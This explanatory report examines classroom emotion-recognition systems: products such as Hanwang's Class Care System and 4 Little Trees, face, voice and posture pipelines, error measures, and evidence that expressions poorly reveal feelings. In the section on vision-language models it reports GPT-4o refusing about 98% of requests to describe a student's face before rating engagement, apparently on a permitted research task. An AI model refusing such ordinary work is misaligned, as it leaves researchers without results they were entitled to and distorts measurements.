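# Emotion AI in classrooms: how systems that infer students' feelings go wrong, and what the errors can do to students

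## What is emotion AI in the classroom, and why do schools want it?

Emotion AI, or emotion recognition, is software that infers a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice or posture. In education, it usually consists of a camera above the blackboard or the webcam in a student's laptop, and a program that converts the images into labels such as "happy", "confused" or "focused". Teachers receive the labels as scores, charts or alerts, and some products also send them to parents. Researchers have worked on such tools since around 2000, and companies have marketed them to schools since about 2017.

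The term "emotion AI" is narrower than the products it describes. In *Automated empathy in education*, McStay prefers "automated empathy" because it covers cognitive states, attention and even intention as well as emotion. Much of the trouble with these systems arises because people can easily mistake a score for one of these things for a score for another.

### Feeling, expression, engagement and attention

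When a student frowns at a geometry proof, the frown is an expression, a movement that others can see or hear. An onlooker may infer a feeling from it, but the feeling is whatever the student is experiencing, perhaps irritation or interest, and nobody else has direct access to it. Engagement means involvement in a learning task. The frowning student may be deep in the proof or may have given up on it two minutes ago. Attention is narrower and means what the student's mind is on at that moment.

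A camera records only a student's facial expression, posture and head direction. Everything else is inferred, and the inference can be wrong in either direction. Many Chinese universities now track the "head-up rate", the share of students whose heads are raised during a lecture. Mao (毛, 2026), in *创新谈丨建智慧教室要把"智慧"用对地方*, a column in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, pointed out that this measure counts a student bent over a calculation as inattentive and one who daydreams while staring at the lectern as a keen listener.

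Two proxies can also give conflicting results for the same person. *Camera Above the Classroom*, a Sixth Tone report on Chinese school cameras, describes one student's weekly record in the Class Care System, made by the Beijing company Hanwang Education. The system put his focused time at 94.08%, against an average of 84.64%, but rated his participation in English class as low because he had answered only one question. The two measures support different conclusions about whether he was engaged, and neither measures how he felt.

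Emotion and engagement influence each other, which gives developers a reason to score them together. According to research reviewed in *When Teachers Smile or Frown* (2026), enjoyment can promote persistence and attention, boredom and anxiety can undermine them, and the difficulty of a task shapes how the student feels. But students can also work very hard while anxious or lose focus while content.

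### The emotions that matter in learning

Many emotion AI products draw on basic emotion theory. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) summarises the theory as holding that humans share a set of inborn, universal emotions, each with a distinct facial expression. The usual six are happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. This is convenient for programmers, whose software can find a face and match it to one of six labels, but less so for teachers, since emotions such as disgust rarely arise in an algebra lesson. *Multimodal measurements enhance insights into emotional responses to immediate feedback* reports that some researchers argue these six emotions bear little relationship to learning.

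Education researchers use a different list. An early version, which *The Confrustion Constellation* traces to Craig, Graesser, Sullins and Gholson, contained frustration, confusion, boredom, engaged concentration (or "flow") and eureka, the moment of sudden understanding. Confusion typically comes when new material does not fit what the student already believes. Frustration comes when repeated attempts fail, and engaged concentration is absorption in the task.

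Enjoyment and anxiety also belong on the list. Control-value theory, the main account of emotions about achievement, explains when they arise. According to *Achievement Emotions Questionnaire–Elementary School*, these emotions depend on how far students think they can influence the outcome and how much the task matters to them. Students who value a task and feel able to master it are likely to enjoy it. They may become bored when the task seems worthless or is poorly matched to their abilities. They become anxious when failure looks possible and their control over the result is low or uncertain.

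A learning emotion depends on what the student thinks about the task, and a camera does not record that. Confusion is also hard to classify because it mixes uncertainty, conflicting ideas and emotional arousal, so it fits poorly into any scheme that gives each emotion its own facial expression. Working through confusion can help a student learn, so software that treated every unpleasant state as a problem would sometimes interrupt students when their confusion was useful.

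Products have often used the wrong list of emotions. 4 Little Trees, a Hong Kong learning platform that CNN (2021) described, identifies emotions including happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear. Huamin Qu and colleagues tried a research system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on toddlers in Japan and university students in Hong Kong. It detected obvious happiness well but often labelled students angry or sad when they were only concentrating, IEEE Spectrum reported. A program with no label for concentration has to give a concentrating student some other label. Qu proposed adding new emotion categories, relabelling the data and retraining the system.

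Researchers have not settled on a replacement, though. *VAD-Net* (2025) cites one scheme for learning with five categories (enjoyment, confusion, distraction, fatigue and neutrality) and another with seven, which adds curiosity and depression. Even these specialist lists include states that are not emotions, since distraction is a lapse of attention and fatigue is a bodily state.

### Scales, labels and error measures

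Some systems rate each moment on two scales instead of choosing from a list of emotions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to excited. Boredom and anxiety are both unpleasant, but boredom is calm while anxiety is excited. The scales capture differences that a single word misses, but they give anxiety and anger similar ratings. A third scale, dominance, can separate the two by measuring how far a person feels in control. *VAD-Net* links dominance in teaching to how well students understand the material, which relates to the role of control in control-value theory.

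Developers of emotion AI need ground truth, the labels they treat as correct when they train and test a system. These may come from self-report, the student's own statement of what they felt, or from an observer label, another person's judgement from watching or listening. For its classroom system, the chipmaker Intel hired psychologists to watch videos of students and categorise the emotions they detected. It kept only the data on which at least two of three agreed, according to Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022). Other developers have hired actors to smile for "happiness" or shout for "anger", as Edward Kang of New York University explains in NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?* A system can match such labels perfectly and still be wrong about what students feel, because the labels record what psychologists judged or actors performed.

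The table lists the terms researchers use to score these systems. The examples for base rate, recall, precision and false alarm rate all use the same invented lesson, in which software checks 1,000 moments. Students are bored in 100 of them, and the software raises 170 boredom alarms, 80 of which are correct.

| Term | Meaning | Classroom example |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | How unpleasant or pleasant a feeling is | Enjoying a puzzle scores high; boredom scores low |
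| Arousal | How calm or excited a person is | Nerves before a test score high; drowsiness scores low |
| Ground truth | The labels that developers treat as correct | Two of three psychologists call a student "confused", so "confused" is the right answer |
| Base rate | How common a state is among all the moments observed | Students are bored in 100 of 1,000 moments: 10% |
| Recall | Share of real cases that the system catches | It catches 80 of the 100 bored moments: 80% |
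| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | 80 of its 170 alarms are right: 47% |
| False alarm rate | Share of moments without the state that the system flags anyway | It flags 90 of the 900 moments without boredom: 10% |
| Kappa | Agreement between two judges beyond chance; 0 is chance level, 1 is perfect | Two observers agree on 80% of clips, but kappa is only 0.38 because both call most clips "engaged" |
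| Concordance correlation (CCC) | How closely predicted scores match reference scores in pattern and level; 0 is no agreement, 1 is perfect | Software follows every rise and fall in a student's arousal but always reads too high, so it scores below 1 |

Kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance, so it can be much lower than raw agreement. Suppose two observers agree on 80% of clips, and each labels 80% of clips "engaged" and 20% "not engaged". If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of clips. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the largest possible improvement over chance: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

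CCC serves a similar purpose for scores on a scale. It equals 2·r·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²), where r is the ordinary correlation, s is each set's standard deviation and m is its mean. A constant error doesn't affect ordinary correlation, but it lowers CCC by increasing the last term in the denominator. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the software always reads 0.2 too high, the ordinary correlation can be 1 while CCC is only 0.67.

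Precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, is the measure most likely to mislead a school, because it depends on how common the emotion is as well as on the software. *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Luján-Mora, 2025) reports 87% precision and 85% recall for an emotion detector inside Moodle, a platform for online courses. Suppose, for illustration, that these figures were for boredom, and that students were bored in half of the test moments. The detector would then have wrongly flagged about 13% of the moments when students were not bored. If the same detector were used in a lesson where students were bored in only one moment in ten, its precision would drop to roughly 43%, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong.

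### The supporters' case

Supporters point out that a teacher can't watch every student at once. Zhang Haopeng, general manager of Hanwang Education, told Sixth Tone that a teacher "only has one pair of eyes" and mostly watches the smartest and naughtiest students, so the average ones get overlooked. One of the company's cameras can cover all 50 students in a room.

Ka Tim Chu, vice principal of True Light College in Hong Kong, used to gauge a lesson from his students' expressions. Teachers may not see any faces online, so when the pandemic moved most of his lessons there, he turned to a platform called 4 Little Trees. Its founder, Viola Lam, a former teacher, told CNN that she used to find out who was struggling only from exam results, by which time "it's too late". She wanted teachers to step in earlier, and says that students who use the platform do better in exams.

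Sinem Aslan, a research scientist at Intel, described the aim to Protocol as "one-on-one tutoring at scale". A private tutor notices when a pupil is lost and tries another explanation, which a teacher with thirty pupils can seldom do for each of them. Some teachers who tried Intel's system in a physical classroom found it useful. One reported catching emotional difficulties that would otherwise have been a surprise, according to a document that Intel supplied. Qu has a more modest hope, that lecturers will learn when students get bored and whether the material is too hard.

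Supporters also answer the complaint that machines misread faces by saying that people do too. Pascale Fung, who directs an AI research centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told CNN that humans are "not good at reading facial expressions" and that the goal is a machine that does it better than the average person. This standard is fair if the alternative is a teacher glancing at students' faces, but less fair if the teacher can ask them instead. Angela Dancey, who teaches first-year English at the University of Illinois Chicago, also finds students' faces hard to read, so she asks them to write down the "muddiest point" of the lesson and goes over it with the class.

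Not everyone in the industry thinks teachers are the right customers for emotion AI. Richard Tong, chief architect at the Chinese company Squirrel AI Learning, told IEEE Spectrum that overworked teachers don't have the time or training to read analytical reports on individual students. He would rather build the technology into AI tutors that adjust their own teaching, with human teachers as head coaches.

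*Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study of the Chinese market by the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, gives two other reasons for the push to put emotion AI in schools there. Parents in a fiercely competitive exam system will pay for anything that promises progress, and government plans reward the adoption of AI. None of the schools that tested Hanwang's system had paid for it, because official incentives covered the installation. The principal of one, Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing, called the system "not very useful" and said the school had it because Zhang was a former student and it cost nothing. The number of schools with cameras is therefore poor evidence that teachers find them helpful.

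### From the laboratory to the classroom

Scientists were tracking emotion through heartbeat, breathing and skin conductivity in the 1800s. Emotion recognition by computer dates from 1995, when Rosalind Picard set out the idea under the name "affective computing". By 2001 Picard and colleagues were working on a computerised learning companion that would watch and respond to a child's emotional state. Sidney D'Mello's Affective AutoTutor, from the 2010s, was designed to detect boredom, confusion and frustration from the learner's face, body movement and use of the computer, and to reply with encouragement. Both were tutors for one learner at a time, meant to detect emotions related to learning.

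Later school cameras watched whole classes. Hanwang launched its Class Care System in December 2017 and piloted it in seven schools. The camera takes a picture every second, and the software sorts each student into one of five behaviours, none of them an emotion: listening, answering questions, writing, interacting with other students or sleeping. In May 2018, Reuters' *AI cameras in Chinese school detect sleepy students* brought wide attention to a system from the surveillance company Hikvision at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, which added emotions and gave each student a real-time attentiveness score. Reuters listed happiness, repulsion, fear, anger and befuddlement among the expressions, while Sixth Tone's list of seven included disappointment and surprise but not confusion. The school's vice principal said the system could improve interaction between teachers and students. By 2021, ARTICLE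 19 had counted 11 companies offering emotion recognition for education in China.

Lam launched 4 Little Trees in 2017 with $5 million in funding. Its use grew during the pandemic, from 34 Hong Kong schools to 83 in the year before CNN's report of February 2021. In 2022 Intel and Classroom Technologies, which sells a virtual classroom called Class that runs on top of Zoom, announced plans to test whether software could detect bored, distracted or confused students. Intel's system combined the webcam picture with information about the task on the student's screen. Intel called the project a research proof of concept and said it had no near-term plans to turn it into a product.

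That June Microsoft (2022) moved the other way and retired emotion inference from Azure Face, a face-analysis service that other companies build into their own software. It cited the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across uses, regions and demographic groups, and privacy. The feature closed to new customers on 21 June 2022 and existing ones had until 30 June 2023, though Microsoft kept the capability for accessibility tools such as its Seeing AI app. McStay reads the announcement more narrowly than the many people who took it as the end of emotion recognition. In his reading, it covered one service, Microsoft promised only to analyse the rest carefully, and rivals such as Google's Cloud Vision still offered to detect emotion from faces.

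In 2026, the classroom systems most clearly in daily use track attendance and posture. 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek) found in *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026) that several Chinese universities routinely use AI to track attendance, head-up rate and front-row seating, though Nanjing University said in November, after a public dispute, that it no longer compiled head-up figures. Emotion AI is easy to overcount here. China's official rumour-checking service for education, 全国教育辟谣平台, complained in *“智慧教室”会侵犯学生隐私？* (2026) that people confuse ordinary cameras with systems that analyse fleeting facial expressions, and options listed in a tender with functions a school has switched on. The service was defending the universities, but both distinctions are sound.

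Emotion detection itself is easier to find in research. Jie and Li's *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom* (2026) describes software that estimates students' emotions from images, sound and text in about 150 milliseconds, then notifies the instructor. Most such work still targets online platforms or laboratories rather than physical classrooms, according to *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* (2026). The sales pitch has hardly changed since Zhang's comparison to a pair of eyes. In August, the US trade publication EdTech Magazine ran *AI as an Extra Set of Eyes* (2026), which recommends using AI observation alongside the teacher's own judgement. The European Union's AI Act, however, bans most emotion inference in schools.

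Nobody knows how many classrooms use emotion AI. Privacy International found no systematic global record of even the wider use of facial recognition in schools when it began work on *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, a world map published in November 2026. The map cites reports of facial recognition in nearly 1,000 Chinese schools, but that figure includes both cameras that gauge "engagement" and cameras that only take the register or open the gate.

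## How does a system get from a face, a voice or a posture to a feeling?

Emotion AI converts a recording into numbers, then predicts which label human judges would have given to a similar recording. Most steps in the conversion discard information. Some of it is irrelevant, such as the wall behind a student's head, but some is what a teacher would have used to interpret the expression.

### From a face to a score

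*Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* (Li, 2026) describes a real-time classroom system that follows the usual order. A detector scans the video at 30 frames a second and draws a box around each face. A tracker matches boxes to the same student by how much they overlap from one frame to the next. Once the system has ten frames of a student, a classifier rates the student's engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration. In a trial with one class of ten students, the whole sequence took less than a tenth of a second per student.

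Tracking matters because a mix-up puts one student's expression in another student's record. *A Real-Time Learning Analytics Dashboard* (Hasnine, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes MOEMO, a system for online classes on platforms such as Zoom. MOEMO matches each face to the nearest face in the previous frame. If the gap between frames is too long, it compares the face with a database of students' faces that the lecturer must upload. It reduces each face to 128 numbers and accepts a match when two sets of numbers are close enough.

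The software then crops the face and aligns it, usually by rotating and scaling the picture until the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. Many systems also locate landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and lips. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) presents a free toolkit that does all this and also estimates gaze and emotion. The toolkit takes about 38 milliseconds per frame without a graphics chip, so an ordinary computer can run it on live video.

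Next, a neural network turns the crop into features, a list of numbers that summarises the picture. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned another task from a much larger set of images. The one in OpenFace 3.0 first learned face recognition, or telling people apart. This is an awkward starting point for recognising emotions, because a network that tells people apart relies on what stays the same when their expressions change. Hu and colleagues therefore train the network further on emotions, gaze and facial movements, but identity can still get mixed up with expression. *VAD-Net* lists differences between individuals as one reason accuracy falls, and cites work that tries to subtract a person's identity from the features before classifying the expression.

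A final layer maps the features to an answer. If the answer is a category, the layer gives each available emotion a score, and the scores add up to 1. OpenFace 3.0 has eight categories: the six basic emotions, contempt and neutral. If the answer is a position on a scale, the network outputs that position as a number. *VAD-Net* uses separate networks for valence, arousal and dominance. Each takes a greyscale picture of a face, only 48 by 48 pixels, and returns a value between −2 and 2.

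*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) points out that scales can distinguish "hot" anger from "cold" anger, which differ in arousal but share a category label. But scales can also build in odd assumptions, as when *VAD-Net* places surprise at −1.6 on valence, almost as unpleasant as disgust at −1.8. That score may suit a student who has just seen an unexpected test, but not one who has suddenly understood a proof.

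A single frame can catch a student mid-blink, so most systems combine several. The simplest method is to average the frames' scores, which dilutes brief expressions. If a student scores 0.8 for confusion during two seconds of a ten-second clip and 0.1 during the other eight, the average is only 0.24. More elaborate systems first run a network that detects patterns across the frames, such as a deepening frown.

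### Action units and the jaw drop

Some systems first score action units, which are numbered facial movements, and then infer an emotion from those scores. The numbers come from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Action unit 12, for instance, pulls up the corners of the lips, and action unit 4 lowers the eyebrows, as in a frown.

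Action unit 26 is the jaw drop, which opens the mouth. To train software to detect such movements, researchers use videos in which people have marked how strongly each one appears, sometimes on a six-point scale. OpenFace 3.0 combines the landmarks with the network's other features and scores each action unit separately. It then adjusts each score based on the others, because facial muscles tend to move together.

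A high score for action unit 26 means that the jaw has dropped, but it doesn't show why. The student may be astonished, starting to yawn or about to answer a question. If the eyebrows have risen too, an emotion classifier will probably label the expression "surprise", although people also raise their eyebrows when they start to speak. Talking can also cause errors in systems that don't use action units. Hasnine and colleagues warn that MOEMO may misjudge students who speak without facing the camera, and that turned heads, covered faces and poor light also cause difficulty.

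The advantage of action units is that anyone can check them by replaying the video. The video shows whether the student's jaw dropped, but it doesn't settle whether the student was surprised.

### From a voice to a score

A classroom microphone picks up everybody, so the software has to work out who is speaking before it can score anyone's voice. In *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings*, Jain, Fütterer and colleagues (2026) address the simplest version of this problem, separating the teacher from the students. Their software removes silences and cuts the speech into overlapping 1.25-second windows. It then turns each window into numbers that describe the sound of the voice and groups similar windows together.

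The software then has to identify which groups belong to the teacher. Teachers usually talk the most, so the average voice in a lesson resembles the teacher's, and the software relies mainly on this resemblance. A small classifier gives each group a probability of being the teacher, and the software labels groups at 0.45 or above "teacher" and the rest "student".

Emotion AI also needs to know which student spoke. In *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments*, Chrzan, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) tried to identify individual speakers in eight maths classes. The average student turn lasted 1.73 seconds, against about 10 seconds for teachers. Voice matching alone identified the right speaker 39.0% of the time. When the researchers added clues from the transcript, such as a teacher calling on a student by name, the software identified students correctly 50.3% of the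 time. It told teachers from students with 99.3% accuracy, so a system can reliably detect that a student is speaking and still attribute about half of the remarks to the wrong student.

Online classes avoid much of this difficulty. In *Towards knowing students’ emotional states from their voices while interacting with teachers*, Nguyen, Hasnine and Ueda describe VoiceMetrics, an addition to MOEMO for students who keep their cameras off. VoiceMetrics can use Zoom's transcript, which already names the speakers.

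Once the system has a student's speech, it extracts features, traditionally measurements of pitch, loudness and timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different even on the same note. Newer systems use self-supervised speech models, which learn from large amounts of unlabelled audio by predicting hidden stretches of it. One of the best known, wav2vec 2.0, produces a list of 768 or 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound, according to *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with High-level Speech and Text Features* (2021). Ten seconds of speech give about 500 lists. An emotion system can average these into one list and add a small final layer that predicts valence and arousal from it.

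*Efficient Finetuning for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition in the Age of Transformers* (2025) reports that such learned features outperform the traditional measurements. But they are harder to inspect, because nobody can say what the 300th number in the list means in the way a teacher can understand "her voice was louder than usual".

### Why tone suits arousal and words suit valence

People tend to speak louder and at a higher pitch when they are worked up, whether they are thrilled or furious. The sound of a voice is therefore a fairly good guide to how worked up someone is, but a poor guide to whether the feeling is pleasant. Knowing what the person said helps to tell whether it is.

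*Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen, 2026) measured the difference on 2,000 short clips of unscripted Finnish. It compared the software's predictions with five listeners' ratings, using concordance correlation (CCC).

| What the software used | Arousal (CCC) | Valence (CCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.686 | 0.213 |
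| Words only | 0.196 | 0.266 |
| Best combination | 0.688 | 0.428 |

The sound of speech predicts arousal (how worked up the speaker is) much better than the words do, and adding the words barely helps. Words predict valence (how positive or negative the feeling is) slightly better than sound does, and combining the two works much better than using either alone. But the best combinations also used listeners' ratings on the other scale, which no classroom system would have.

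Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, show that the split exists even inside models that receive only sound. They took a speech model they had trained to predict emotion from podcasts, transcribed the test recordings automatically, and had a synthetic voice read the transcripts in a neutral tone. This kept the words roughly the same but removed the emotional tone. The model's CCC for arousal fell from 0.745 to 0.041. For valence it fell only from 0.634 to 0.386, even though the transcripts contained about one error for every three words. The model had learned to pick up words from the sound and used them to predict how pleasant the speaker's feelings were.

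But it used them crudely. Adding a negation to a neutral phrase lowered the predicted valence from 0.565 to 0.450 on a scale from 0 to 1. Negating an unpleasant phrase should have raised the prediction, but didn't. The researchers suggest that the model had picked up a weak pattern in its training data, where speech with more negations tended to be slightly less pleasant. A student who says "this isn't hard" could get a lower valence score because of the word "isn't".

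Words can also be slightly more useful than tone of voice when a system chooses between emotion categories. In *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), a model that used automatically transcribed words scored 51.5% on a measure combining precision and recall, compared with 49.3% for the best sound-based model. In a classroom, both methods have little to analyze when a student says only a word or two.

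### Posture, head pose and gaze

A camera at the front of a classroom often captures faces that are small, turned away or half-hidden. *Attention-Guided Dual-Stream Learning for Group Engagement Recognition* (2026) notes that face-based methods depend on a frontal view, stable lighting and a clear picture. The body is easier to see from a distance, so many systems use posture as well.

The software usually represents each student as a stick figure. *Context Matters* (2026) describes an earlier system that located the joints of the upper body, calculated the distances between them and the angles of the bones, and used these numbers to sort each student into one of four behaviours, such as leaning over the desk. Deciding that the student is bored takes a further inference, which could be wrong because a student might also lean over a desk to read small print.

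Head pose is the direction the head points, and gaze is the direction the eyes look. MOEMO labels a student "focused" if the gaze angle is between 35 and 135 degrees and the estimated line of sight is short enough, and "distracted" otherwise. Like the head-up rate, this rule counts against a student who looks down to take notes.

Other projects infer disengagement from smaller signs. *On the development of an AI performance and behavioural measures* (Niculescu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental classroom in Singapore where iPhones on the students' tables logged head position, gaze and facial features. The researchers suggest that frequent blinking or yawning can indicate disengagement, though it can also indicate that a student went to bed late.

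In *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?*, Platt, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) use a language model to interpret students' posture and gaze. Their system blurs the faces, records 25 points on each body and estimates where each student is looking. It then deletes the video and gives the coordinates to the language model, which writes a minute-by-minute account of each student's behaviour. The model often treated a look to the left as distraction when the student could have been looking at a second screen. Deleting the video protects the students' privacy, but the teacher then can't check the account against it.

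Unlike many others, their system records a student's posture as "unknown" when something blocks the view or the software detects the body points with low confidence. This is more useful to a teacher than a wrong label, though the researchers treat the large number of unknowns as a limitation to fix.

### Combining the signals

Since each signal is weak by itself, developers often combine several, a method called fusion. In early fusion, they join the features from the face, voice and body into one list and train a single model on it. In late fusion, they score each signal separately and then combine the scores. VoiceMetrics uses late fusion. It estimates emotion from the tone of voice and from the transcript, and combines the two estimates with adjustable weights. It then checks how closely the student's words match the lesson topic and turns all of this into an engagement score. When Nguyen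 and colleagues published the design, they had not yet measured how accurately it recognised speech.

Late fusion can hide disagreement between signals. Suppose a system scores a student's confusion at 0.9 from the face and 0.1 from the voice. With equal weights the result is 0.5, the same as if both scores had been 0.5. A teacher would want to know that the face and voice scores conflicted.

Fusion helps most when the signals carry different information, as tone and words do for valence. It can't supply information that all of the signals lack. For example, neither a frown nor a sigh shows what question is on the student's worksheet. Intel's system was an exception because it also had information about the on-screen task.

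### Asking a general model

A vision-language model is a general AI model that accepts pictures along with written instructions. A developer can give it a picture of a student and ask what the student feels, instead of using the specialised pipeline.

Wang, Yang and Chen (2025), in *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions*, gave two vision language models 5,000 pictures of students watching instructional videos. The models had to classify each student as confused, distracted, happy, tired or neutral. The prompt defined a confused student as one who appears confused, "such as frowning or showing signs of puzzlement", so the meaning of a frown was largely fixed in advance. The models also had to reply with only the category, which makes the answers easy to count but leaves no way to mark a picture as ambiguous.

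The wording of a prompt can greatly change how a model rates a student's engagement. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) tested five models on clips from DAiSEE, a widely used collection of 9,068 ten-second webcam videos of online learners. The models were given only one frame, from the middle of each clip. LLaVA-1.5 matched the official engagement label 5.3% of the time with one prompt and 39.0% of the time with another, on the same pictures.

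When a prompt asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe the student's face before giving a rating, the model refused in about 98% of cases. The researchers' program recorded every refusal as level 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. They disclosed this and noted that it made the model look more accurate than it was. A dashboard that did the same would show a normal-looking engagement rating for a student the model had not assessed.

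All five models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so these figures probably understate the performance a school could get today. A better model might be less sensitive to wording, but given the same single frame and definition of confusion, it would still have to guess what happened before the picture was taken and what the student was looking at.

### One frown, from pixels to dashboard

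Suppose a student called Leila frowns at her algebra for ten seconds during an online lesson. She has just found the mistake that was holding her up and is working out how to fix it. She is concentrating hard and is rather pleased with herself.

The table shows Leila's path through a system based on a lightweight model that Li designed for cheap hardware. The trial with ten students used a larger model. The steps come from Li's design, but Leila, her scores and the threshold are invented.

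| Step | What remains | What is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Record the clip | 300 colour frames | The ten minutes she spent stuck |
| Find and crop the face | A small grey picture of her face in each frame | Her desk, her notes and the algebra |
| Sample the frames | 10 frames, one per second | 290 frames, including a half-second smile |
| Score the emotions in each frame | Neutral 0.34, angry 0.30, sad 0.16, disgust 0.08, fear 0.06, surprise 0.04, happy 0.02 | Concentration, which has no label |
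| Drop three unreliable categories | Neutral, disgust, surprise and happy: 4 scores per frame, 40 in all | The separate scores for angry, sad and fear |
| Combine the frames and classify | A confusion score of 0.58 | The way her expression changed |
| Apply a threshold of 0.5 | "Confusion: present" | How close the call was |
| Update the dashboard | "Leila: confused, 10:42" | Any sign that this was an estimate |

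Li removed anger, fear and sadness because the network was bad at detecting them, which is a reasonable way to reduce noise. But in Leila's case, those categories held 52% of the total score, since a frown looks more like anger or sadness than like happiness. The scores that reached the later layers were enough to calculate that more than half of the total had gone elsewhere, but not that most of that share had gone to anger.

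When the software crops the image to the face, it removes the context of the lesson. A teacher who could see Leila's page would notice the crossed-out line and the correction beside it. Some context is easy to restore. Platt and colleagues are considering giving their language model the positions of the board, screen and door. That would help with the student who looks to the left, but not with Leila, because the system would also need to know what she was working on and how far she had got.

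The model doesn't know what Leila's face usually looks like. Some people's eyebrows sit low when they are relaxed, and some people frown whenever they read. A teacher who has known Leila for a year can compare today's frown with earlier ones. The model can compare it only with patterns from its training data, which often comes from adults. Goyal and colleagues found a related problem when they examined the features inside CLIP, one of their five models. The pictures clustered by student and visual appearance rather than by level of engagement. A developer could give each student a personal baseline, but the school would then have to collect and keep more data about every child's face.

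A threshold, or cut-off, turns the model's score into a label and hides its uncertainty. Leila's 0.58 and another student's 0.97 produce the same word on the dashboard, while a score of 0.49 produces nothing. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove Leila's false alarm, but the system would then miss a confused student who scored 0.65. No threshold avoids both errors, so the choice depends on which one does more harm. A score of 0.58 can be read as a 58% chance that Leila is confused only if the developer has checked that about 58% of students with such scores are confused.

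Another cut-off, which the teacher never sees, is in the training data. The people who labelled DAiSEE rated confusion as very low, low, high or very high. Li's method merges everything above "very low" into "present", because the higher levels were too rare to learn separately. By Li's counts, 2,133 of the 2,974 clips in that group, or 72%, were rated "low". So when the dashboard shows "confused", the closest match in the original labels is often "low" confusion.

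The next step depends on the product. MOEMO has no label for confusion, so it might label the same frown "angry" or "sad". Unless the teacher changes the setting, it sends an alert only after a student has seemed disengaged for more than 30 seconds, so ten seconds of frowning would not trigger one. The frown would still count towards the pie chart of the class's emotions and the report the teacher can generate after the lesson. A school that kept such reports could add the frown to a longer record of Leila.

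## Can anyone tell what a student feels from the outside?

The system that labelled Leila "confused" can be no better than the human judgements it learned from. So it matters whether feelings show consistently on faces, and whether people watching a student agree with the student about what the student feels. Psychologists have argued about the first question for decades. Fewer studies address the second, but their results mostly agree with one another.

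### From anger to a scowl, and back again

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether each of the six basic emotions has a facial expression dependable enough for an onlooker to infer the feeling from it. Two of the review's tests matter most for a classroom.

Reliability is how often a feeling produces a given expression. For anger and scowling, it is the probability that an angry person scowls, written P(scowl | angry). Specificity is how exclusively the expression goes with that feeling. A scowl is specific to anger if people rarely scowl when they are not angry, which means P(scowl | not angry) is low.

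To judge from a scowl whether a student is angry, a teacher or a camera needs a third probability, P(angry | scowl), which is the chance that a scowling student is angry. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of judgment a reverse inference because it runs from something visible back to its hidden cause.

The reliability figures are low. The review relies on a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols of 47 studies with about 3,600 participants. Most such studies show people something meant to provoke an emotion and record what their faces do. The expected expression appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 15% to 25% by emotion. By the review's standards, 70% or more is strong evidence of reliability, 20% to 39% is weak evidence, and anything below 20% is no support. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in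 New Report*, Barrett put the figure for scowling in anger at about 25% and added that angry people may also cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp.

Children at home gave a similar result. In one study described in the review, videographers filmed families for four days, and coders picked out situations likely to make a child angry, such as homework, squabbles with siblings and refused requests. The children raised their voices 42% of the time and whined about 21% of the time, but scowled only 16.2% of the time. The researchers suggested that whining works better because a parent can easily ignore a face. However, the coders had to assume that the children were angry, and if some were not, the true rate of scowling in anger could be higher.

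Specificity is mostly unknown because few studies report how often an expression appears without the emotion, although Barrett and colleagues mention that people also scowl when confused or concentrating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that students are angry in 200 of 10,000 moments in a series of lessons, and scowl in 25% of those 200. Suppose they also scowl in 5% of the other 9,800 moments, because they are thinking hard or squinting at the board. Only 50 of the 540 scowls, about 9%, would then occur when a student is angry.

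| | Scowling | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Not angry | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 540 | 9,460 | 10,000 |

P(scowl | angry) is 50 out of 200, or 25%. P(angry | scowl) is 50 out of 540, or about 9%. Both start from the same 50 moments, but they divide by different totals, so knowing one doesn't give you the other. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(angry | scowl) = P(scowl | angry) × P(angry) / [P(scowl | angry) × P(angry) + P(scowl | not angry) × P(not angry)]

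Even with perfect reliability, meaning every angry student scowled, the top left cell would hold 200 moments and only 200 of 690 scowls, or 29%, would mean anger. Higher specificity would help more. If students scowled in only 0.5% of the moments when they weren't angry, about half of all scowls would mean anger, even with reliability at 25%. A school would therefore need to know how often its students scowl for other reasons, which researchers have seldom measured.

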